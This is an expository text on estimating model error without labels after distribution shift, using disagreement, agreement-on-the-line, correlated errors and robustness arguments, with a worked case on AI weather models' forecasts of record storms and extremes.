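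Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, tested a storm generator on the most extreme storms in a ten-year rainfall record of southeast Texas. They removed these storms, 96 rainfall sequences including Hurricane Harvey, and trained the generator on the rest. They then gave it the initial rainfall of each removed storm and requested 32 extreme continuations. For a typical removed storm, 34.4% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

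The generator could evidently produce storms more extreme than those in its training data, but it tended to make them too long and too wet. For two watersheds near Houston, its median rainfall for one day of Harvey was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues therefore recommend using the storms for stress tests, but not for estimating how often floods will occur without further calibration.

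Assessors can check other stand-ins for the future in a similar way. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) fitted climate models to the cooler season and tested them on the warmer one. It then compared the results with those of models fitted to data from 1979–1988 and tested on data from 2019–2025. The seasonal test was a useful guide where the warming signal was strong enough.

Another reply is to use simulators built by different people on different principles. Lanzante and colleagues made their coarse data by averaging their detailed data, so the two differed only in resolution. They suggest pairing two separate climate models instead, which would add the kinds of mismatch that occur in practice. If a method does well with several such pairs, its success is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one simulator, although errors they all share would remain.

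Failure in simulation is more informative than success. If a model fails under a simulated mechanism that fits the source data, those data don't rule out failure in deployment. Success shows only that the model works under the mechanisms someone thought to simulate. Success is even weaker evidence when the simulation is easier than deployment. For example, Rampal and colleagues gave downscaling models inputs averaged from the same simulation the models had to predict. In normal use, the inputs come from a separate global model with its own errors, so the researchers regard the errors they measured as likely lower bounds.

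A model can score badly because the simulator produced unrealistic cases. Before anyone rejects the model, an expert should check that the cases that caused the low score are realistic, just as they would check perturbed inputs.

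## Comparing the model with independent models

An assessor can also run the deployment inputs through a model that somebody else built and count how often its answers differ from those of the model being assessed. This needs no labels. It can reveal errors that refits of one model share, provided the other model doesn't make the same errors.

### What disagreement proves

As with refitted models, every disagreement means at least one model is wrong. If two models disagree about 12% of a new hospital's patients, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one of them is wrong about 6% of patients or more, but the disagreement rate doesn't show which one.

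The same reasoning works for larger groups of models and for numerical predictions. If five models split three to two on a patient, at least two of them are wrong. If one model predicts a yield of 3 tonnes per hectare and another predicts 5, at least one is off by a tonne or more.

Agreement sets no ceiling on error. The table shows two yes-or-no models that are each wrong on 20% of cases.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Disagreement | Chance that a shared answer is wrong |
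|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Independent | 4% | 32% | 5.9% |
| Partly shared | 12% | 16% | 14.3% |
| Identical | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Without labels, the assessor can see only the disagreement between the models. In the last row the models show no disagreement, but a shared answer is no more reliable than either model's answer alone.

An assessor who knows the comparison model's error rate in deployment can put an upper limit on the deployed model's error rate. Whenever the deployed model is wrong, the comparison model either disagrees with it or is wrong too. If the comparison model's error rate were 3%, a disagreement rate of 12% would put the deployed model's error rate between 9% and 15%. But finding the comparison model's error rate in the new setting is usually as hard as finding the deployed model's.

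### Solving for the error rates

Three models can be enough to work out every error rate, if their errors are independent. For two yes-or-no models with error rates *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, independence means that the disagreement rate *d*<sub>12</sub> satisfies

1 − 2*d*<sub>12</sub> = (1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − 2*e*<sub>2</sub>).

Three models form three pairs, and combining their equations gives

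(1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>)² = (1 − 2*d*<sub>12</sub>)(1 − 2*d*<sub>13</sub>) / (1 − 2*d*<sub>23</sub>).

If the disagreement rates are 26%, 34% and 38%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *e*<sub>1</sub> is 10%. The other two error rates are 20% and 30%.

Error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% fit the data as well as rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, because reversing every true label doesn't change how often the models disagree. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) describes this symmetry and two ways to break it. One is to assume that most of the models do better than chance. The other is to use logical constraints between labels. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one is wrong. On four real datasets, the paper's accuracy estimates were within a few percent of the true values.

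Neither remedy helps if the errors aren't independent. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of cases. Half of those errors are on the same cases for all three, perhaps because the models learned from the same mislabelled records, and the rest are independent. Each pair then disagrees on 17.8% of cases, and the formula gives an error rate of 9.9% for every model, which leaves out almost all of the shared errors.

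### When disagreement equals error

The rate at which two separately trained copies of a neural network disagree is sometimes a surprisingly good estimate of their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on 10,000 small photographs and compared pairs of the classifiers on new photographs from the same source. When the two copies had separate training data and different random starting values, the average error rate was 33.6% and the average disagreement 34.8%. When they shared training data and differed only in their starting values, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%. The disagreement could have been anything from zero to twice the error rate.

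Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the copies, taken as a group, are calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that "yes" is the right answer in 70% of the cases where 70% of the copies answer "yes".

- Two copies picked at random disagree on 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of them.
- One copy picked at random is wrong when the truth is "yes" and it answers "no" (0.7 × 0.3), or the reverse (0.3 × 0.7), which is also 42%.

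The same holds for every other level of agreement, so it holds overall. If calibration is imperfect, disagreement and error differ by at most a measure of the calibration error, added up over all classes.

The proof allows for distribution shift only if calibration holds in the deployment setting. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that this makes the argument circular, because checking calibration requires the labels the method was supposed to replace. They trained 25 networks on one collection of small photographs and tested them on another. Calibration was worse on the new collection, and in both collections it got worse as they included cases with more disagreement. The guarantee is therefore weakest for new data and high-disagreement cases, where an assessor would most want it.

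Jiang and colleagues' tests under shift had mixed results. The tests used pictures of the same seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate for most pairs of styles. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. The ImageNet copies described earlier also disagreed on far fewer ObjectNet images than they got wrong.

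Disagreement can still rank models by accuracy when it gives the wrong error rate. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy after a shift, reports a rank correlation of 0.979 between agreement and accuracy on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, although calibration failed badly on that dataset. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that estimates of accuracy taken directly from agreement on RxRx1 were off by 8.7 points on average. A team working with those images could use disagreement to pick the better of two models, but not to decide whether either was good enough.

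### Training models to find mistakes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, train extra models, called check models, whose only job is to expose the deployed model's errors. A good check model agrees with the deployed model where it is right and disagrees where it is wrong. Agreement on the right answers is usually easy to get, because both models learn from the same labelled data. The difficulty is that a check model can repeat the deployed model's mistakes, which makes the accuracy estimate too high. The method tries to prevent this as follows:

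1. Train several check models on the source data.
2. Mark each deployment case where their majority vote differs from the deployed model's answer.
3. Give each marked case the majority's answer as a temporary label, and train new check models on the source data plus these cases, with a small weight on the temporary labels.
4. Repeat this several times. The estimated accuracy is the share of cases left unmarked at the end.

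A check model can be useful even when its predictions are wrong. If the deployment data contain a kind of object that appeared in no training image, the check models only need to make varied wrong predictions to expose the deployed model's error.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions on 59 pairs of source and deployment datasets. The first trains the check models from different random starting values. The second also adjusts them so that the features they compute have similar distributions in the source and deployment data. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points.

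| Data | Average confidence | Different starting values | Matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Damaged small photographs | 35.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife cameras | 38.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Product reviews | 29.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Matching features worked less well on the wildlife photographs, where some species were much more common than others and the mix of species changed between settings. In that case, forcing the features to match can align one species with another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the better version takes some knowledge of the data.

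Average confidence may also be a weak baseline here. In Baek and colleagues' tests on wildlife photographs, it was off by only 4.5 points. Baek and colleagues used different models and took the better of the results from raw and recalibrated confidence scores.

The paper's theorem assumes that the check models are rarely wrong where the deployed model is right, and that they are either right or vary in their predictions where it is wrong. It makes no explicit assumption about the deployment data, but an assessor would need labels for those data to confirm either condition.

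### Agreement on the line

Another approach compares many models' accuracy on source data with their accuracy on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted this comparison in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and found that, for many common shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. An assessor who knew that line could estimate a model's deployment accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line requires labeled deployment data.

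Baek and colleagues found a way to draw it without them. When accuracy followed a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agreed with each other also followed a line, with almost the same slope and height. The method has five steps:

1. Collect at least three neural networks for the task, and preferably dozens. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on source inputs and on deployment inputs.
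3. Convert every rate with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 90% becomes 1.28. This makes the relationship straighter.
4. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + *b*.
5. Use the same *a* and *b* to convert each network's source accuracy into an estimate of its deployment accuracy.

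Suppose the fitted line has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.3, and a network is right on 90% of source cases. On the probit scale, 90% is 1.28, so the line gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.724, or an estimated deployment accuracy of about 77%. A refined version of the method, which also uses the network's agreement with each of the other networks, was usually more accurate.

If the pairs' agreement rates do not fall close to a line, accuracy probably doesn't either, and the assessor shouldn't use the estimate. Baek and colleagues counted a linear fit as strong if its R-squared was 0.95 or more. The table compares the errors, in percentage points, of the refined version, average thresholded confidence (ATC), and treating agreement as accuracy.

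| Shift | R-squared for agreement | Agreement on the line | ATC | Agreement as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected small photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Newly collected small photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
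| Tissue images | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

The average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points across the shifts with a strong line. It was about 5 points for the two shifts without one, and the warning sign would have caught both.

The warning sign can miss some failures because it tests whether agreement follows a line, not whether accuracy follows the same line. CIFAR-10.2 passed with an R-squared of 0.996, but its agreement line had a slope of 0.84 and its accuracy line a slope of 0.77. This is probably why its error was the largest among the shifts that passed. The slopes also differed for random forests and other models that are not neural networks, even when both agreement and accuracy followed a line.

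### Extending the method to foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, often through a short period of further training called fine-tuning. Copies of one foundation model may be too alike for the method to work, because brief fine-tuning changes them only slightly. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make the copies differ: random starting values for the last layer, a different order of training cases, and a different random subset of the training data.

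Agreement and accuracy reliably followed the same line only when the copies differed in their random starting values. When the copies differed in the order of their data or in the subset they used, they agreed with each other almost as often on shifted data as on source data, so the method predicted too small a drop in accuracy. For a version of CLIP tested on damaged photographs, the average error was 15% of the true accuracy with random starting values, 37% with reordered data and 36% with subsets. An assessor who used reordering or subsets would have had no obvious sign of the problem, because the agreement rates still fell close to a straight line.

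Mixing families of language models also worked. Fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families fell on one line for both accuracy and agreement. For questions about shifted collections of text, the refined method's errors were 2% to 6% of the true score, compared with 4% to 24% for ATC. The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The method was also unreliable for foundation models without fine-tuning, which is how many people now use them.

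### Where the line breaks or reverses

Models that are more accurate on source data can be less accurate on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images after giving each training label a 50% chance of corruption. The training data also linked regions of the world to labels in a way that did not hold in the shifted test data. Among networks that had memorized every corrupted label, those with higher source accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted data. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together, as they usually do. They also rose together, though less consistently, when training stopped before the networks had memorized the corrupted labels.

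A model can memorize a wrong label only by relying on nuisance features, which are details unrelated to the right answer. Each may have only a small effect, but a shift can push many of them in the same direction. Suppose a model scores a case at +1 and outputs "yes" for any score above zero. If it gives 20 nuisance features a weight of 0.02 each and the shift lowers each feature by 1, the score falls to 0.6 and the output is still "yes". With 100 such features, the score falls to −1 and the output becomes "no". Larger training sets contain more wrong labels to memorize, so in the researchers' simulations, accuracy after the shift fell as the dataset grew, even though source accuracy rose.

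Broken models can also produce a strong line. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, used language models to turn census records into lists of numbers, then trained classifiers on these to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Many of the classifiers gave everyone the same answer. The accuracy of such a classifier is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so they all land on the same point of the plot. A clump of identical points some distance from the rest can produce a high R-squared by itself. Anyone using the method should first remove models that give nearly every case the same answer.

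The benchmarks may also make the line look more dependable than it is. A model can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, which helps as long as cows stand on grass. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular benchmarks show the line because their shifts leave such shortcuts mostly intact. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* supports this with evidence that benchmarks reversing the shortcuts do not show a strong upward line.

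Pooling can hide the problem even within one benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of related cases in which models with higher source accuracy tended to have lower accuracy after the shift. Some groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will always find some groups by chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for groups that large. A hospital whose patients mostly resemble such a group could be misled by a line that fits the pooled data very well.

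*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) measured whether a language model that improved on one shifted test during fine-tuning also improved on others, after adjusting for its performance on source data. The correlations were positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models. Good performance under one shift is therefore weak evidence of good performance under another.

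### How models come to share errors

All of these methods depend on models making different mistakes, but models can make the same mistakes for many reasons. Two teams may train on the same public dataset, with the same gaps and wrong labels. They may copy the same software, start from the same foundation model, or use readings from the same faulty device.

Errors can overlap even if the teams share nothing, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose every model is wrong on 5% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and a fifth of cases are hard. Each model's overall error rate is then 16%. If errors were independent across all cases, two models would both be wrong on 2.6% of them. If errors are independent only within each group, both models are wrong on 7.4%. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and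 the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Climate scientists have studied dependence between models closely, because they often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. Modelling centres borrow code from one another and build new models from old ones. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti, Masson and Gettelman grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models that came from the same centre or shared code tended to be grouped close together. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Pennell and Reichler estimated that a collection of 24 models was equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones.

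A simple formula shows why extra models can add so little. If *n* models have errors of similar size and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them reduces random error by as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2.

Two independent models also agree when both are right, so similar output doesn't prove dependence. The evidence for dependence is correlation between their errors, which an assessor can measure only where labels exist.

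Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. The most accurate model available for comparison may therefore repeat the mistakes of the model being judged.

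### The debate over robustness

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what agreement between imperfect models can prove. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins observed that every model of a living population simplifies something, so he recommended studying a question with several models that simplify different things. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

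Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that the argument works only if one of the models is known to be true. In that case, anything that all the models imply must also be true. If every model is false, or nobody knows whether one is true, their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption. Orzack and Sober also questioned what it means for models of the same thing to be independent.

Weisberg gave the method a more modest role in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), arguing that finding the same result in many models helps to identify the shared assumption that produces it. For example, many models of predators and prey imply that a poison that kills both will increase the proportion of prey. The models differ in detail, but in all of them the growth of predators depends on catching prey. The models can't show whether real animals meet that condition, so applying the result to them requires separate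 evidence. Parker argued in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that agreement among the climate models of the time did not by itself justify greater confidence in their predictions, because nobody had established the conditions under which it would.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) offers the most practical answer to the critics. A new model adds evidence if it rules out a rival explanation for the agreement so far, even if it isn't independent of the earlier models in every respect. It can rule out that explanation only if it would probably have disagreed with the earlier models had the explanation been true.

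The kidney model described earlier may have learned hospital routines instead of signs of illness. A second network fitted to the same records could have learned the same routines, so agreement between the two wouldn't address that worry. A model that uses only blood chemistry, without the time or number of tests, couldn't rely on those routines directly. If it gives the same warnings as the first model, hospital routines are a less likely explanation for them.

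### Choosing a comparator

The choice should therefore start from a specific way in which the deployed model could be wrong.

| Suspected flaw | Comparator likely to share it | More useful comparator |
|---|---|---|
| No training cases of some kind | Another network fitted to the same records | A model fitted where such cases are common |
| Wrong labels in the source data | Any model fitted to those labels | A model fitted to a different measure of the outcome |
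| Wrong form of relationship | The same kind of model with a new seed | A different kind of model, or one built from known mechanisms |
| Faulty readings | Any model that uses the same device | A model that uses other measurements |

Before relying on agreement between two models, the assessor should run both on labelled cases that neither has trained on, ideally from a hospital whose data were not used to fit either model. Suppose each model gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong on 10% of these cases. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 1% of cases, and a shared answer would be wrong 1.2% of the time. If both are wrong on 4% of cases, a shared answer is wrong 4.5% of the time, which is still below the 10% for either model alone but almost four times the rate under independence. The models may share more errors in deployment, especially if many cases there are hard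 for both.

A mechanistic model is often the most useful model to compare against. It calculates predictions from known processes, such as how a crop uses water or how the kidneys clear a drug, instead of learning from labelled examples. Gaps in the source data therefore affect it less, and experts can question its assumptions because they are written down. Physical laws such as the conservation of mass also hold where nobody has collected labels.

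Suppose a model fitted to satellite images predicts 5 tonnes of wheat per hectare in an unmapped region, while a crop-growth model calculates that the season's rain could support at most 3 tonnes. Either the satellite model is wrong or the calculation is, for example because the rainfall figure is wrong or because it assumes that nobody irrigates the fields. An agronomist can check the rainfall and the irrigation without waiting for the harvest. A disagreement between two satellite models would give the agronomist much less to investigate.

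An independent model can be a useful check even if it is less accurate than the model being assessed. A crop-growth model with larger errors on ordinary fields can still expose an impossible prediction, although its frequent small disagreements will mean little. The assessor should therefore decide in advance how large a disagreement warrants action, based on how much the two models differ on source cases.

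Mechanistic models can be less independent of the learned model than they look. Scientists often tune a mechanistic model's uncertain quantities to past measurements, which may be the same ones used to fit the learned model. Both models may also use the same rainfall map. Sometimes the learned model is trained on a mechanistic model's output, as happens when AI weather models learn from records of past weather that a physical model helped reconstruct. The assessor should trace where both models' data came from before counting their agreement as evidence.

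## A worked case of AI weather models and extreme storms

Researchers have applied many of these checks to AI weather models, and each year's weather shows which of the checks could be trusted.

An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state a few hours later. Developers usually train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI models, takes 20 variables such as wind and pressure at points across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to what happened next in ERA5. To forecast five days ahead, the model repeats this step 20 times, using each prediction as the input for the next.

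FourCastNet contains no physics equations, so it can learn how hurricanes behave only from the weather in ERA5. A storm stronger than any in that record has no counterpart in the training years or in any held-out year. Climate scientists call such a storm a gray swan, meaning an event that is physically possible but has never been observed.

### Retraining without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used past storms as gray swans. They trained FourCastNet on five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015, then tested it on Category 5 storms, the highest category on the hurricane scale.

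| Training data | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | Times when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which roughly means a storm of Category 3 to 5 |
| Random removal | The same amount of data (a quarter) from the same seasons, but no strong storms |
| No strong Pacific storms | Times when pressure fell below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
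| No strong Atlantic storms | Times when pressure fell below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The random removal is a control that shows whether having less data is enough to harm the forecasts. The researchers trained five networks on each version of the data, starting from different random values. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

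In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on the full or randomly reduced data predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using these forecasts would have expected a Category 3 storm and seen no sign in them that they were wrong.

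The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would strengthen for about a day and then almost stop strengthening. When the forecast began a day after that point, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards pressures in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

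This did not show up in the usual scores. Networks trained with strong storms and networks trained without them did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the tracks of Category 5 storms. A storm's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

Checking whether each variable was within its training range would not have helped either. Cyclones outside the tropics, which were still in the training data, can have pressures as low as Lee's. But they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. Wind and pressure are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm, so training on cyclones outside the tropics did not prepare the networks for hurricanes.

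Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast winds near a storm's centre balanced the forecast pressures, as physics requires. The two did not balance within about 200 km of the centre, even in the networks trained on all the data, so the check could not be used to distinguish the useful networks from the dangerous ones.

Including strong storms from another ocean in the training data made a large difference. Networks trained without strong Pacific storms still forecast that every Pacific test storm would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full dataset. Results were broadly similar when the Atlantic storms were left out instead. Evidently FourCastNet can apply what it learns in one ocean to another, as long as the storms work in the same way.

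The experiment used only one model and tested a large jump, from 988 to 970 hPa. The networks did predict pressures a few hPa below the lowest tropical pressure in their training data, so they might be able to forecast a tropical storm only slightly stronger than any in that data. Tsao and colleagues did get their generator to produce rainstorms well beyond its training data, but they had requested extreme storms, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that a storm will become extreme.

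### Rain that was new only to Dubai

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the 33 mm maximum for that area in the AI models' training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast over 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

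These forecasts seem to contradict the cyclone experiment. The Dubai study explains the difference by distinguishing two ways a model could forecast a local record. It could extrapolate from weaker events in the same place, or it could learn from equally strong events of the same kind elsewhere, which the study calls translocation. The training data contained many similar storms that had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

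To test this explanation, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours and left Dubai's own data unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly. Its global accuracy barely changed over 72 test dates.

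This is good evidence that rainfall elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai, but it is weaker than the evidence from the cyclone experiment, because capping hides heavy rain and also trains GraphCast to predict that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a clear demonstration would require retraining the model from scratch, which they considered too expensive.

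Training on stronger events elsewhere was not always enough for an accurate forecast. The researchers picked the five heaviest storms of the same kind from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from how developers train these models. *WP-MIP*, an international comparison of weather models (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), explains that scores based on squared error encourage smoothing. If a model forecasts a band of heavy rain 100 km from where it falls, the score penalizes it twice, for rain that did not fall and for rain it missed. Forecasting lighter rain over a wider area reduces the risk of this double penalty, but it removes the peaks.

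### Records across the globe

Single storms can be unrepresentative, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger test. It counts a value as a record if it was more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, although many came from neighbouring points in the same weather event.

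Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all days, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the highest value in the training data for each location. The three models also tended to make errors on the same events, so someone who compared them only with one another could have missed the problem.

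Two groups challenged this conclusion in October 2026. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the three AI models each give a single forecast, which training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of the average looks too low on days chosen because they turned out to be extreme. Suppose the possible temperatures for a certain kind of day follow a bell curve with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. A perfect forecast of the average is always 38°C, but days that turn out hotter than 40°C average about 41°C, so the forecast looks about 3 degrees too low on those days and almost 5 degrees too low on days hotter than 42°C. An error that grows with the margin therefore does not prove that there is a cap.

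This doesn't fully explain why HRES did better on the same records. In the example, a single physical run that picked one of the possible temperatures at random would also average 38°C on those days. The choice of reference data seems to matter too. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 and found that the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5. But when they scored every model against the European Centre's own analysis of the weather, HRES did best. For the strength of record winds, HRES did better whichever reference they used.

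Both groups also tested newer AI models that produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts showing the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022, using a score that penalizes both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' penalties were 18% to 34% lower for heat records and 34% to 41% lower for cold records. Ten days ahead, they were only 2% to 10% lower for heat records. Results for wind were mixed, and one AI ensemble did clearly worse than the physical one.

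The results for the most extreme heat are less reassuring. Only 28 cases in the 2022 data beat the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. In forecasts made two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physical ensemble on those cases. They scored better overall at that threshold because they produced fewer false alarms.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39% to 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the European ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind. A standard statistical correction reduced the European ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, so many of its misses came from a fault that forecasters can fix. WeatherNext 2 still had better overall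 scores after that correction. The study defined records using data up to 2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. For some of these records, the training data may therefore have already included equal or greater heat at the same location.

All three studies used local records. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that an event without precedent in one place may have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training data. The studies are therefore better evidence of how AI models handle events like the Dubai storm than of how they would handle a storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979.

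### Better tracks, weak winds

The newer AI ensembles have forecast cyclone tracks very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated forecasts of 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the area around the storm's actual position. Google DeepMind's FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, outscored the European ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough usable forecasts to compare.

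FGN's peak winds were still too weak at short and medium lead times, and the European ensemble's were closer to the reference data. FGN did reproduce the tendency for lower-pressure storms to have stronger winds, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

A model may forecast winds that are too weak for reasons other than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 itself understates the peak winds of cyclones, partly because its grid is too coarse to represent a storm's core. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Google DeepMind model, WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms to address this. In tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, its average track error at five days was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European ensemble. Its average error in wind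 speed at three days was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a detailed American physical model designed for hurricanes. Better training data on wind speed can evidently correct much of the weakness without a finer grid.

The US National Hurricane Center received experimental forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones during the 2025 Atlantic season, and its forecasters have begun to use them to prepare official forecasts. They rely heavily on averages of several models. Alet and colleagues found that adding WeatherNext Cyclones to those averages, with a suitable weight, improved track forecasts by about 28% on average and intensity forecasts by about 6%.

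These results are compatible with the withheld-storm experiment because the training data for FGN and WeatherNext Cyclones included strong storms, so a Category 5 hurricane in 2025 was not a new kind of event for either model. The networks trained by Sun and colleagues also forecast tracks well, even with no strong storms in their training data. Good tracks therefore can't show whether a model would predict a storm stronger than any it was trained on, and neither can accurate winds for storms within the observed range. We can't tell from these evaluations whether FGN would pass the withheld-storm test.

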